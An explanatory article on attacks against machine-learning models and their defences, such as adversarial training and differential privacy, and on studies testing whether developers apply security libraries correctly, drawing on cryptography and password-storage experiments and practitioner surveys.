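# Can developers apply machine-learning security defences correctly? What studies of practitioners show

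## The attacks, the defences and the people expected to apply them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models through their inputs, training data or outputs, and of defences against those attacks. Many of the defences are available as free software libraries, and the makers of several libraries count ordinary practitioners among their users. A practitioner here is a data scientist, machine-learning engineer or software developer who builds or deploys models and is not a security specialist. Researchers have used interviews, surveys, hands-on tests and analyses of issue trackers and code repositories to study whether practitioners can apply the defences correctly. Most of the hands-on tests concern libraries for differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset, and far fewer concern libraries that protect a model against manipulated inputs.

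Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model. Partner websites send an applicant's details through an API (an interface that lets other programs query the model) and receive a score and a decision. A manager asks the data scientist who trained the model to protect it. She has no security training, so she looks for a library and installs it, which takes a minute. The library does the computing, but she still has to work out who might attack the model and what they can change. She then has to choose a defence against that attack, set its parameters in the units of her data, and test the result with an attack about as good as a real attacker's.

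### Four attacks on a credit-scoring model

An evasion attack is a change to an input, often small, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. A rejected loan applicant might restate the loan's purpose, ask for a different term and resubmit until the score crosses the threshold, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for models that work on tables, points out that applicants control only some of the features, because the lender's systems compute others. The features also have to agree with each other, so an instalment must match the amount, the term and the interest rate.

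In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour, which researchers call a backdoor. A dishonest broker could supply records of invented customers who share some odd detail and always repay, and the retrained model might then approve anyone with that detail. IBM Research's 2018 release post *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes a traffic-sign model that is accurate on ordinary signs but classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticky note on it. Ordinary testing will not find this backdoor because the test data contain no sticky notes.

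Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. The attacker sends many made-up applications to the API, records the scores and trains a second model on the applications and their scores. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it also lets the attacker test evasion attacks privately, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to give higher confidence scores for records they were trained on. Someone who holds a person's details could submit them, notice an unusually high confidence score, and conclude that this person once borrowed from the lender.

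Applications built on language models face prompt injection as well, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence against evasion is adversarial training: training a model on inputs altered by an attack so that it resists such alterations. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss L, a measure of error, small on average over examples x with correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst nearby input in place of each example:

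min over θ of E [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x′, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The perturbation bound r is the largest change to an input that the defence should withstand, and the double bars denote the size of a change. For images, this size is usually the largest change to any single pixel.

The inner maximum is an attack that the training program must run on every batch of examples. The program starts from a random point within r of the original input and computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each feature to increase the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, reduces any change larger than r back to r, and repeats. After the last step, it adjusts the model's parameters using the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

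The choice of attack used in training matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with a large bound, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against the repeated version. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against the strong attack predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task when trained normally.

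Even when adversarial training works, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The larger CIFAR-10 network in that work classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Results have improved since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a model with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 75.28% under a standard suite of attacks. Across 186 robust models on four image benchmarks, the mean accuracy loss against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. About half of those comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one; exact matches alone give a range of 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel complains that papers rarely report the ordinary model's accuracy. Someone deciding whether to deploy a defence needs to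 know how much accuracy would be lost, but a reader who sees only 84% cannot tell whether the loss was two points or ten.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Their best model also needed 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing is used. They attribute this limit to the attacks, which, even within the customary bound, change some images so much that people no longer see the original class either. Setting r therefore means claiming that no change smaller than r should alter the right answer. People can check this by eye for photographs, but it is much less obvious how far an applicant's stated income can move before the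 right decision changes, and a software library cannot supply that figure.

Most of this evidence comes from images, but the lender's data is tabular. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural-network designs on about 1.2 million real credit requests, each with 28 features, using an attack that preserves the relations between features.

| Model design | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: under attack |
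|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the first two designs, the defence works very well and also improves ordinary accuracy. It does little for the third and ruins the last two. Simonetto and colleagues found that every design could benefit from adversarial training with at least one method of adding synthetic data, so the last two designs don't always fail. But a practitioner who uses the same training procedure with a different model can get anything from a large gain to a useless classifier. A useless classifier is easy to notice. The third result is more worrying, because a model with 65.5% ordinary accuracy appears to work.

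### Differential privacy

Adversarial training does nothing to hide who was in the training data. Differential privacy does: it is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an output, and programs usually achieve it by adding random noise. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a noisy query or a whole training run, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

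Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by ε; users normally keep it well below one divided by the number of people in the data. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, seeing the output can shift an attacker's odds that a given person is in the data by a factor of at most exp(0.5), about 1.65. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is weak.

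The amount of noise needed depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. For a numerical query with sensitivity Δ, noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with scale Δ/ε is enough. This works because one person's data can shift the centre of the noisy answer by at most Δ, and a shift of that size changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most exp(ε).

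Suppose the data scientist wants to publish how many borrowers defaulted. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 2 and the published figure is off by about 2 on average. The sum of all borrowers' incomes is harder because a single income has no upper limit. She has to set one, say 200,000 dollars, and reduce higher incomes to it. The sensitivity is then 200,000 and the noise scale 400,000, or 40 dollars per borrower if there are 10,000 borrowers. If she leaves the sensitivity at 1 by mistake, the program adds only about 2 dollars of noise to the total, so the result is very accurate but hardly protects anyone.

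Several queries on the same data together satisfy differential privacy with a budget equal to the sum of their ε values and the sum of their δ values. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 each come to ε = 5. More refined accounting gives lower totals in some cases, but developers still have to track the budget, and a library can count only the queries run through it. The same accounting applies to training a model, which takes many steps. At each step, the program caps each record's influence on the parameter update, adds noise to the update, and counts the step towards the budget. This limits membership inference but reduces accuracy somewhat, and it does not protect the model against evasion.

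Adversarial training and differential privacy have unrelated parameters with confusingly similar names. Libraries for adversarial training often call the perturbation bound r "eps", and libraries for differential privacy call the privacy budget ε "epsilon". A larger r means training the model to resist stronger attacks, whereas a larger ε weakens protection by permitting more leakage.

### The libraries

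The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the library that comes closest to the data scientist's request. IBM launched it in April 2018, at first mainly for image recognition, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists its intended users as researchers who want to benchmark attacks and "developers composing and deploying secure machine learning applications". Version 1.0 extended the library to conventional models and tabular data, which IBM meant especially for business users, whose data, like the lender's, is often in tables.

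The library now covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, the popular machine-learning frameworks, and data from images and tables to audio and video, according to its PyPI project description, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*. Pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version and counts about 1.9 million downloads of the library in total, including automated ones. The library's documentation index has more than fifty entries for evasion attacks alone, some of them versions of the same attack for different frameworks, and lists nine training defences.

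Using one of them takes only a few lines of code. The user wraps the model in an object from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), passes it to a trainer and calls a function named "fit", as in other machine-learning libraries. The arguments are harder to get right. According to ART's *art.defences.trainer* documentation, the trainer that follows Mądry's method has a default bound, eps, of 8, meant for CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 255. The matching attack, which a user might well run afterwards as a test, has a default eps of 0.3 in the ART documentation. Mądry and colleagues used that bound for a different dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

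If the data scientist has scaled her features to lie between 0 and 1, as many people do, the trainer's default lets the simulated attacker turn any applicant into any other, so the model can learn nothing. The opposite mistake is to test an image model on the 0–255 scale with the attack's default. The attack can then change each pixel by less than a third of one brightness level, and nearly any model will pass. The attack also accepts a mask that marks the features an attacker cannot change, which would suit a credit model, but the user has to know to supply one. Nicolae and colleagues advise users to consider the data range when they set the bound, and the trainer's documentation warns that "very careful evaluations are required to assess its effectiveness case by case". The warning is right, but a practitioner without security training lacks the skill to carry out those evaluations.

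Other libraries, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, mainly supply attacks for measuring how robust a model is. AdverTorch also includes defences. RBC Borealis, the bank research group behind it, said it built the toolbox for researchers and practitioners with "some algorithmic understanding of the methods".

Differential privacy has its own libraries. Some, such as OpenDP, Tumult Analytics and IBM's Diffprivlib, compute noisy counts, sums and averages over tables. Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy add noise while a model trains. These libraries handle much of the arithmetic, including generating the noise and often tracking the total privacy budget spent, but the user normally still chooses ε and sets the data limits that the library can use to derive the sensitivity.

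### The people expected to use them

These practitioners are technically skilled. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 of them, with between one and fourteen years of experience. Most were data scientists or data engineers, and their models forecast sales, transcribed conference calls or recommended banking products. They learned what their projects, employers and degree courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. The sample came from a freelancing platform and leaned young and male, so it cannot show how common this is, but it shows how a capable person can work in the field for years without learning about such attacks.

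The main obstacle is probably less the mathematics than thinking about an opponent, which ordinary data science training does not teach. An evasion attack uses the same gradients as model training, applied to the input instead of the model's parameters, and a good data scientist could learn that in an afternoon. Data scientists learn to minimise average error and to check the result on held-out data from the same source, which is sound as long as nobody chooses inputs to cause a mistake. An attacker looks for the rare input on which the model fails and sends that one. Differential privacy conflicts with another habit data scientists learn, looking at their data often and from every side, because each published look uses up part of the privacy budget.

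In the credit-scoring results, ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Simonetto and colleagues compared five designs that had accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5% after ordinary training, and a data scientist would reasonably have picked the highest. Under attack, their accuracies ranged from 0.0% to 53.6%, and the most accurate design was the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy.

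## How to test whether a developer has applied a defence correctly

To test whether practitioners can apply a defence, researchers give them a library and a task, then examine what they built. The method comes from research on cryptography and password storage, where developers had long been writing insecure code with sound libraries. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography, nearly 90% of which contained at least one of six common mistakes. A count like this doesn't show why developers made these mistakes. The library might be confusing, its documentation might be poor, or the developers might have copied an old blog post. An experiment can separate some of these causes because the researchers decide who uses which library.

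Experts who inspect the libraries can misjudge what other people find easy, although inspection would cost less than a test with developers. Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) reviewed cryptography libraries for the programming language Rust and then gave two of them to 28 students. The students did better with the library the researchers had considered less usable.

### An experiment with five cryptography libraries

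Acar and colleagues emailed about 50,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 256 of them finished the study with usable answers. Each worked with one of five cryptography libraries, assigned at random. Some had symmetric tasks, where one key both encrypts and decrypts. They had to generate a key, store it safely, and encrypt and decrypt a text. Others had asymmetric tasks, where a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts, and they also had to validate a certificate, a file that ties a public key to its owner.

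Two reviewers first checked whether each solution ran and completed the task. If it did, they checked its security against a list they had prepared, and classed it as insecure if it contained even one error, such as a key that was too short. The table gives the results for the symmetric tasks. The odds (successes divided by failures) are relative to those for PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries. The last column is a satisfaction score out of 100.

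| Library | Odds of working code | Odds that working code is secure | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 | 19.3 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 | 11.3 | 67.2 |

M2Crypto's small lead over PyCrypto in security could be due to chance, as could the small leads of cryptography.io and PyNaCl in working code. The other differences in the two odds columns are statistically significant but imprecise. For example, the plausible range for Keyczar's 24.5 is about 6 to 95.

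Participants found Keyczar the hardest to get working, although it was designed to be easy, and they strongly criticised its documentation. The few working solutions were usually secure because Keyczar sets the algorithm and key size automatically. PyCrypto leaves such choices to the developer. Eleven participants chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them mentioned blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code.

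These results show why the reviewers scored working code and secure code separately. If they had recorded only whether the code ran, PyCrypto would have looked like a reasonable choice. The security figure alone can also mislead, because it leaves out solutions that didn't work. On the asymmetric tasks, Keyczar users produced 7 working solutions out of 51, and 6 of those 7 were secure. Those 6 were 86% of the working solutions but only 12% of the 51 requested.

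A developer notices when a program crashes and either repairs it or gives up on the library, but insecure code that works goes into the product unnoticed. At the end of their study, Acar and colleagues showed participants their own code and asked whether it was secure. For 78 of the 396 working solutions (19.7%), the participant said the code was secure but the reviewers had found it insecure.

### An experiment with password storage

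The participants in that study knew that security mattered. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, tested what happens when nobody mentions it. They extended an interview-based study of 20 students, which Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) had reported in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*

A website should hash passwords instead of storing them as plain text. Hashing is a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The website should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. In one study, forty computer science students at the University of Bonn had eight hours in a laboratory to write the registration page of a social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely, and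 told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with built-in functions for storing passwords, and the rest used JSF, which required them to write the hashing themselves.

Twenty-six of the 40 students produced a working registration page. Of the 20 told to store passwords securely, 12 did so (7 of 10 with Spring and 5 of 10 with JSF). None of the 20 without those instructions did, and only two tried. One of the two had secure storage working, but he accidentally deleted part of his code, couldn't repair it, and handed in a working page that stored passwords unprotected.

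Naiakshina and colleagues counted secure storage even if the registration page didn't work, because the rest of the task was mainly a distraction. Acar and colleagues scored security only in working code. Both rules make sense for their purpose, but the resulting percentages aren't directly comparable.

The figures concern encryption and passwords, so they are not failure rates for machine-learning defences. Researchers can use the same method to study those defences, and they will have to make the same decisions.

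### Choosing the tasks and assigning the tools

A short task keeps volunteers from dropping out, but it can also alert them to the security problem. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their result with an online test of 307 GitHub users, who had to complete a single function for storing passwords. Nobody had told these users to think about security either, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords as plain text. They were more experienced than the students, which may explain part of the difference, but it is also easier to notice the problem in a task consisting only of password storage than in an eight-hour project, where developers have many other things to get working.

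Researchers also have to decide how much code to supply. Acar and colleagues gave participants a skeleton to fill in and a ready-made program to test the result. This made the solutions easy to compare, but they acknowledge that they could not learn how participants would have designed their own tests. That would be a serious loss in a study of adversarial training, since designing the test attack is one of the hardest parts of the job.

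Random assignment matters because developers who choose their own tools differ in other ways. A cautious developer may pick the library with the strictest defaults, and researchers may then attribute the effect of that caution to the library. Naiakshina and colleagues also balanced the groups by the programming skills students had reported beforehand.

Randomly assigned groups can become less comparable when people drop out. Among those who agreed to take part and were given symmetric-cryptography tasks, 48 of 136 PyCrypto users reached the final survey, compared with 26 of 136 Keyczar users. Those who persisted with Keyczar may have been unusually able or patient, in which case the results somewhat overstate how securely people use it.

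### Deciding what help to allow and what to tell participants

Developers normally look things up, and what they find affects what they build. Acar and colleagues asked participants to use only the official documentation if they could, and to report anything else they consulted. Naiakshina and colleagues let students use the web and recorded which pages they visited and what they copied. All 12 secure solutions contained security code copied from websites, and no student who wrote the code unaided stored passwords securely. Copying led PyCrypto users to an obsolete cipher, whereas most of these students found pages with good current examples.

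If participants cannot search the web, a study measures only the library and its documentation. Otherwise, the results also depend on what is online at the time. Researchers now also have to decide whether to allow coding assistants, which many developers use for everyday work.

Telling participants that security matters changes what a study can measure. Fourteen of the 20 students who were given security instructions attempted secure storage, compared with two of the 20 who were not. Researchers comparing libraries should give the instruction, because otherwise most participants won't use the functions being tested. To find out whether developers would protect anything on their own initiative, researchers have to leave the instruction out and explain the deception afterwards.

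Studies that give participants the same instruction as the students can show whether the data scientist would succeed when her manager asks her to protect the credit model, but they don't cover people whose managers never ask for protection.

Asking people what they would have done is no substitute for testing what they do. Of the 14 instructed students who believed they had stored passwords securely, nine said they would have done so without the instruction. The results of the students who weren't given the instruction suggest that most of the nine were wrong.

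### Recruiting and screening participants

Students are inexpensive and easy to recruit, but one objection to studying them is that they would take more care in a real job. Of the 28 students without a secure solution, 15 claimed they would have stored the passwords securely for an employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this objection in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers, with a median of six years' experience in Java, to write a registration page with JSF. They revealed the study only after the developers had finished the work and been paid.

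In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers whose contract asked for secure storage provided it, compared with 4 of the 22 whose contract didn't mention it. So the freelancers did little better than the students, although they thought the site was real. They also made some mistakes that no student had made. Eight ended up using Base64, a way of rewriting data as text that anyone can reverse without a key, and one said "It is very tough to decrypt".

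Freelancers from a single website don't represent all professionals. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) extended the password research to developers employed by companies. Pay also affects who takes part. When the job offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it at 100 euros and 14 of 20 at 200 euros.

Participants need enough general skill to reach the part of the task the researchers are studying. Six students who were given security instructions never attempted secure storage, and all six blamed technical difficulties. One couldn't get the database connection to work and had no time left for the passwords, so researchers can learn little from his failure about how hard secure storage is.

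Screening also has to cover knowledge of the defence, since experts may be able to use a library that other people can't. Multiple-choice quizzes are quick, but people can guess the answers. Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, moved three people from the expert group to the novice group after an interview showed they understood less than their quiz scores suggested.

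### Watching the work and scoring the result

Finished code rarely shows why a developer made a choice. In a think-aloud test, participants say what they are thinking while they work, so an observer can hear that someone has mistaken ε for an error tolerance, or has kept a default because it looked official. Talking may also make people slower or more careful than usual, so their times may not be comparable with those from a silent test.

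Recordings provide some of the same information. Naiakshina and colleagues saved every version of the code that students compiled, so they know that one uninstructed student had secure storage working before he deleted it.

Reviewers usually score the result by comparing it with a reference solution or a list of requirements. They have to set the passing standard in advance, and it makes a large difference to how many submissions pass. In the freelance study, anyone whose submission left passwords unprotected was asked to store them securely. After that, 29 of the 43 submissions counted as secure under a standard that accepted any hash function. On the researchers' finer scale from 0 to 7, only 11 submissions scored 6, the highest mark achieved. Nine scored 1 because they used MD5 without a salt. MD5 is an old, fast hash function, so an attacker who steals the database can try an enormous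 number of password guesses.

A checklist works well for encryption, where specialists agree on which ciphers and key lengths are acceptable. Adversarial training is less predictable: in the credit-scoring tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the same procedure made one model robust and ruined another. Reviewers therefore also need to attack the participant's finished model. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. To find out which, reviewers can run the same attack on two models of their own, an undefended one that it should defeat easily and a properly trained one whose accuracy under attack they already know.

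Differential privacy needs another kind of check, because a single noisy answer could have come from almost any amount of noise. Reviewers can read the code to see which limits and ε the participant set. They can also run the query a few thousand times on made-up data and check that the answers vary as much as the required noise implies. This would expose a developer who left the sensitivity of an income total at 1. Matching variation does not fully prove privacy, because the library could still have a fault elsewhere, so reviewers still need to read the code.

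### The measures

A solution is complete if the code runs and gives an answer of the right form, and correct if it also gives the intended protection with acceptable accuracy. Keyczar's 12% and 86% illustrate why a report should give correct solutions as a share of all participants as well as of those who completed the task.

Completion time is useful mainly for comparing correct solutions, because some of the worst solutions are also among the fastest. One freelancer who was asked for secure storage used Base64 and finished in three minutes. Another added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. The median time was a little over three hours.

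Error recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and fixing it. Observers can record how many errors participants recover from, how long recovery takes and whether the error message helped. These measures only cover errors that participants notice. A silent failure is a mistake that removes or weakens protection without an error message or a visible loss of function. Participants don't try to recover from these mistakes, so a developer who makes one may appear to have less trouble than the others.

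Most studies also ask participants how they liked the tool, often with the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements, and participants rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), the first is "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones. With s₁ to s₁₀ as the ratings,

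SUS = 2.5 × [(s₁ − 1) + (5 − s₂) + (s₃ − 1) + (5 − s₄) + … + (s₉ − 1) + (5 − s₁₀)]

Suppose a participant answers 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3. The odd-numbered answers contribute 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14 points and the even-numbered ones 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13. The total is 27, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 67.5. Scores range from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. Acar and colleagues give 68 as the average for consumer products, and none of their five libraries reached it.

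SUS measures how satisfied people are with a library, not whether the code they write with it is secure. PyCrypto users gave their library 63.9 on the symmetric tasks, only slightly less than the 67.2 for cryptography.io, although the odds that their working code was secure were about nineteen times lower. People can't tell from using a library whether a cipher is obsolete or a noise scale is too small, so a high score may simply mean that nothing interrupted them.

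### A silent failure, step by step

Suppose a developer has an image classifier that takes pixel values from 0 to 255. She wants it to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels in any pixel, so the perturbation bound r should be 8. She copies a bound of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 from an online recipe into the adversarial trainer of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

The recipe is correct for a different library, Torchattacks, which supplies attacks for PyTorch models. Its documentation lists defaults of 8/255 and 2/255 and requires image values between 0 and 1. The trainer in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) defaults to 8 and 2, but the ART documentation allows decimals for both, so a fraction is valid and would be correct for images scaled from 0 to 1. The warning she needs is in the documentation of HEART-library, which builds on ART. Its *Projected Gradient Descent*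 page tells users to specify pixels from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, "matching input data".

Her bound is 8/255, or about 0.031 of one brightness level, which is 255 times too small. Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, and saving the picture would erase a change this small, so she is training the model to resist alterations that can't exist in the files it will receive.

The code runs and training finishes. The model's ordinary accuracy hardly changes, which the developer takes as good news. An expert would be suspicious, because adversarial training on images normally reduces accuracy somewhat. She then tests the model with an attack that uses the same bound of 8/255, and it passes, but an undefended model would very probably pass too.

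In a study, the developer would score 1 for completion and, if the reviewers looked in the right place, 0 for correctness. A reviewer who sees 8/255 in the code may accept it because it is a standard value, so the checklist has to make reviewers compare the bound with the range of the data as it enters the model. The quickest check is to subtract the original images from the altered ones and look at the largest difference. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it should be close to 8, but here it is 0.031.

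The reviewers should then attack the model with their own program, using r = 8. The attack should break her model about as easily as an undefended one, while a properly trained reference model should keep a substantial part of its accuracy. The reviewers need to load the images themselves, because they will repeat her mistake if they reuse her code and her bound.

Automated code checkers would probably not help much. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) propose a system that runs functional tests on code, then uses fixed rules to analyse the security of code that passes. This order is sensible, and automation makes scoring easy and repeatable. But they point out that such rules cannot consider context, and here the number is wrong only because of the data it is used with.

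Finally, the researchers should show the developer her code and ask whether the model is now protected. If she says yes, they have found a silent failure. If she says she wasn't sure about the units, the documentation left her in doubt, which is easier to fix.

### How many participants a comparison needs

Suppose that 30% of practitioners apply a defence correctly with an old library, and researchers want to know whether a new one raises this to 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This chance is the study's power. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, n, uses the two proportions, their average of 45%, and the values 1.96 and 0.84, which correspond to the 5% and the 80%:

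n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

The comparison needs about 84 people. Fisher's exact test, which many of these studies use because it is valid for small groups, is more conservative and needs nearly 50 per group. A study of four libraries would need close to 200 practitioners, each for an hour or more.

Suppose there are only six people per group, and one of six succeeds with the old library and five of six with the new one. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There are 924 ways to distribute six successes among twelve people, and 74 of them are at least this uneven, so p = 74/924, or about 0.08, which is above the 5% threshold. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a study of this size would reach significance only about 4% of the time.

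A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence that two tools are equally good. In the freelance experiment, 6 of 20 developers on the lower pay sent a secure first submission, compared with 11 of 22 on the higher pay. The p-value was 0.22, and Naiakshina and colleagues rightly advised against dismissing payment as a factor. Very large effects can be significant even in small groups. Among students, 14 of 20 who were instructed made an attempt, compared with 2 of 20 who were not, and the p-value was about 0.001 after correction for testing several hypotheses.

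Many studies in this field are too small for the comparisons they make. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK: I Have the (Developer) Power!*, reviewed 54 papers on security studies with developers and other technical specialists, and found that only 9.3% included a statistical power calculation. Twenty studies reported enough detail to check their power, and 11 of them had less than 80% power to detect even effects that are large by the usual standards. Average power for medium-sized effects was 46%.

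Small studies are much better at discovering mistakes than at ranking tools. If 30% of practitioners would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of six participants makes it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If one participant trains a model with the wrong bound and believes the model is protected, that shows the mistake can happen, and a think-aloud recording may show what led to it. Researchers need larger groups to estimate how often practitioners make the mistake, or to test whether another library would prevent it.

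## Interviews and surveys on what practitioners know about attacks

Outside a hands-on test, where researchers set the task, a data scientist has to suspect an attack before looking for a defence. Several research groups have therefore asked practitioners which attacks they know, which ones worry them and whether they have encountered any. None of the groups observed anyone using a defence, so the answers can suggest whether practitioners would think of protecting a model, but not whether they would succeed.

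### What practitioners recognise

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only five reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by adding the three government organisations that gave no clear answer.) One security analyst worried mainly about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

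Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and banking. If these organisations were unprepared, smaller and less cautious ones were probably no better prepared at the time.

The interviewers also asked each organisation which of eleven attacks would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model extraction, but only two chose evasion, the attack that adversarial training addresses. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that so many organisations chose poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages.

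Many of the security analysts believed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and similar frameworks already resisted such attacks. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to install a separate library.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. In a pilot study, 41 people from AI-related companies and 32 students described threats and defences in their own words. The researchers used the answers to list four attacks and 14 defences for an online questionnaire. They advertised it on social media from July to October 2020 and did not pay participants. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students.

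The four attacks were evasion, poisoning, inversion (querying a model to extract information about its training data) and impersonation (imitating a person's record, for example to gain access). The questionnaire briefly explained each one, so respondents could recognise an attack they knew under another name. Even so, 24% were unfamiliar with all four. Between 10% and 20% ticked the box saying they had implemented solutions against a given attack. The paper says these people had implemented the attack itself, but the questionnaire did not include that answer.

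Few respondents had implemented adversarial training or differential privacy. Hardly any had used the eight libraries on the list, which included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans and Foolbox. TensorFlow Privacy was the only library that about half of the respondents had at least heard of.

Boenisch and colleagues also combined 13 of the answers into an awareness score, and the median was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale runs from the least aware respondent to the most aware, so a group of experts could produce the same median, which makes the 24% better evidence of low awareness. The score also leaves out adversarial training, because answers about it were too weakly related to the rest.

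The score can still be used to compare participants' knowledge. It rose with years of machine-learning experience (a correlation of 0.36) but not with academic degrees, and it was nearly unrelated to how important participants considered security. About 65% called security important or very important, though Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some said so because the survey's introduction had announced the topic.

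The respondent quoted in the paper's title explained that the systems were mainly for research, not production. Of the 83 respondents, 48 used machine learning in academic research, often alongside other work. Ignoring attackers can be reasonable if a model is never deployed.

### Drawing the pipeline

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 practitioners to make drawings, because tick-box answers cannot show whether someone understands how an attack reaches a model. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do and where it might fail.

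The participants worked at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and used a shared digital whiteboard. Participants described a current project and drew its pipeline, the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the finished model. The interviewers first asked where security problems could start, what an attacker would want and which countermeasures were in place. They then gave participants written descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add any relevant attack in a different colour, to distinguish these additions from what they had raised unprompted.

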